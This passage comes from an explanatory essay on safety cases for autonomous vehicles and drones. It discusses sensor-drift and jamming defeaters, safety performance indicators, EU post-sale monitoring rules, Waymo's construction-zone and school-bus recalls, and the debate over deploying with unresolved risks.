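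The doubt about drift is that the sensors may shift more between inspections than the simulator assumes. A lidar turned by half a degree misplaces a landmark 200 metres away by about 1.7 metres, which is most of the two-metre error allowed in the position claim. The company therefore sets half a degree as its limit. It flies 59 drones over farmland for 300 hours each, which takes two months at five hours a day, and measures every mount. The largest shift is 0.3 degrees. By the same reasoning used to bound the gap in the second section, the company can be 95% confident that at most 5% of drones would have a larger shift in 300 hours.

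It sets the inspection interval at 150 hours. The margin is a judgement, because drift may speed up as the mounts age and the two-month campaign included no winter. The position claim now fails if a busy depot skips the inspections.

The doubt about jamming stays open. The company can't get time on an authorised range until the following year, and a range test would resolve only the part about the receiver and antenna. In the meantime, the company excludes areas with reported interference and routes over schools and main roads, where a blind landing would do the most harm, but someone could still switch on a jammer elsewhere.

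The claim about signal loss is therefore still unsupported, and so is the top claim that the drone navigates safely throughout its ODD. The company can't present its case as finished, but it can ask the authority for a temporary permit limited to, for example, 20 drones over thinly populated suburbs. People on the ground would then bear the jamming risk even if nobody had formally accepted it, so the permit should name the person responsible.

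### What reopens a closed defeater

Evidence applies only to the software version, hardware and location that the team tested. A new software release may filter lidar echoes differently, a replacement sensor may have a weaker laser, and a new city may have sea fog or more overhead wires. Each change should reopen the doubts it affects, though the team need not repeat every flight. After a software update, the drone company can first run its recordings from real fog through the new version. If the new version detects the masts later than the old one did, the company has to fly again.

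Authorities already review some planned changes in this way. By August 2026, Waymo had expanded its service area and added a new vehicle platform. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the accompanying update to its passenger safety plan. For automated valet parking, the European Commission requires a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

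Unplanned changes are harder to catch. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. The drone company might use these:

| Indicator | Threshold | Doubt to reopen |
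|---|---|---|
| Known masts that the drone detects at less than 40 metres | More than 1 in 100 | Fog |
| Flights that continued in visibility below 200 metres | Any | The accepted risk of missing a fog bank |
| Shift in a sensor mount at inspection | More than 0.3 degrees | Drift |
| Loss of satellite position outside the excluded areas | Any | Jamming, with the area closed until someone explains the loss |

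An indicator needs a source of truth other than the sensors it checks. A drone that never detects a mast can't report the miss, but the company can find it afterwards by checking the flight against a map of known masts. Indicators also take time to reveal a problem. If an update causes a late detection on one flight in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 500 flights a day, that takes six days.

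European law requires similar monitoring. Under Annex III, Part 5 of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of serious collisions that happen while the automated system is engaged. A collision counts as serious if someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold that Part 5 does not specify. Manufacturers have one month to report other problems they need to remedy, such as a vehicle driving outside its ODD or failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year, they must report totals per hour or per kilometre for these events, as well as for maintenance problems, tampering and failures that made the vehicle call for a remote operator.

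The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. If much of that assessment came from simulation, this requirement is in effect a check on the reality gap, but aggregate figures can hide a problem confined to one situation. For example, a car that drives between cones into a construction zone without hitting anything does not trigger immediate notification. If the zone is inside the ODD, the one-month deadline applies only when the manufacturer judges the risk unreasonable and changes the vehicle. Otherwise the event is included only in the yearly report's aggregate figures.

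### Faults that appeared on public roads

Waymo opened driverless freeway trips in Phoenix to its own employees in January 2024, after structured tests, simulation and driving on public roads (Waymo, 2024). It opened the service to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). The cars used the same software and sensors as in the city. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo adapted the system to freeways with closed-course and simulation testing.

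In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Neither bad weather nor worn hardware was involved.

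The 13 events fell on only three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake, so a single night of roadworks can produce a cluster of failures. The fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, so the 13 events average out to about one per 4 million miles, but that rate is a very poor measure of how the cars behave at a closed lane.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The recall report lists these changes but gives no test results for them. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

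The repair did not solve the problem. In the autumn, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because it considered the recurring incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News reports. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events.

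The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The published conditions don't specify how many trials are required. By the formula above, showing that a car handles 99% of closures correctly would take 299 different closures without an error. Several cars passing the same cones would count as one closure.

New software can reopen a settled question, as a Waymo recall over school buses shows. A long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), field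 monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case.

Monitoring had worked, and Waymo had validated the fix before releasing it. But a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see the violation and act on it. Waymo's own count of school buses passed, divided by the number encountered, would be better evidence.

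### The dispute over operating with open doubts

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European law has made learning from vehicles on public roads part of how it regulates them. Regulators can't fully inspect an automated vehicle's behaviour in a laboratory, so Regulation 2022/1426 moves towards testing on public roads and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment that keeps expanding. Type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

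The physical tests before approval are too few to establish the overall risk, so Eriksson is right that much of the uncertainty remains when the vehicle goes on sale. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) takes a similar view of the public's position and proposes that companies share part of their vehicles' data through a trusted entity, to give the communities being experimented upon some compensation and control.

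The opposing argument is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. People hurt by human drivers during the wait did not agree to that risk either.

On city streets, current crash data support this argument. At its current mileage, Waymo's lower rate of crashes with serious injury or death (see the second section) means about ten fewer such crashes every three months, if people would otherwise have driven the same miles. Some would have taken a bus or stayed at home, so the real reduction is probably smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles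 tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

These data don't settle the freeway question, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. They also describe an average, and Waymo's good record at intersections doesn't protect road workers while they are behind the cones. Those workers are the people most at risk if a car drives into a closed lane.

Another problem with the argument from delay is that it applies only to a system that already drives better than people, and most of the evidence for that comes from miles driven after release. That evidence was missing when the first driverless cars carried passengers, and is still missing for conditions the cars have only begun to meet. Eriksson's objection is therefore strongest at the start of each expansion, and the argument from delay gets stronger as the cars build up a record in the new conditions.

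California's order shows that an authority can restrict part of a service without stopping all of it. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on surface streets, where their record is good. The restriction makes some trips longer and shifts others to human drivers, but it leaves most of the measured benefit in place.

People still disagree about who should be exposed to risk during the first miles in a new condition. Waymo gave its employees driverless freeway rides for 22 months before it invited the public. This protected paying passengers, but the car was just as dangerous to road workers as it would have been with a customer inside. A trained driver behind the wheel protects both passengers and road workers, and Waymo says it will continue testing on freeways that way. Such testing is slower and more expensive, and a driver who has watched the car behave well for weeks may react too late,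 but it lets a company collect physical evidence about an open doubt without relying on the car alone to keep the public safe.
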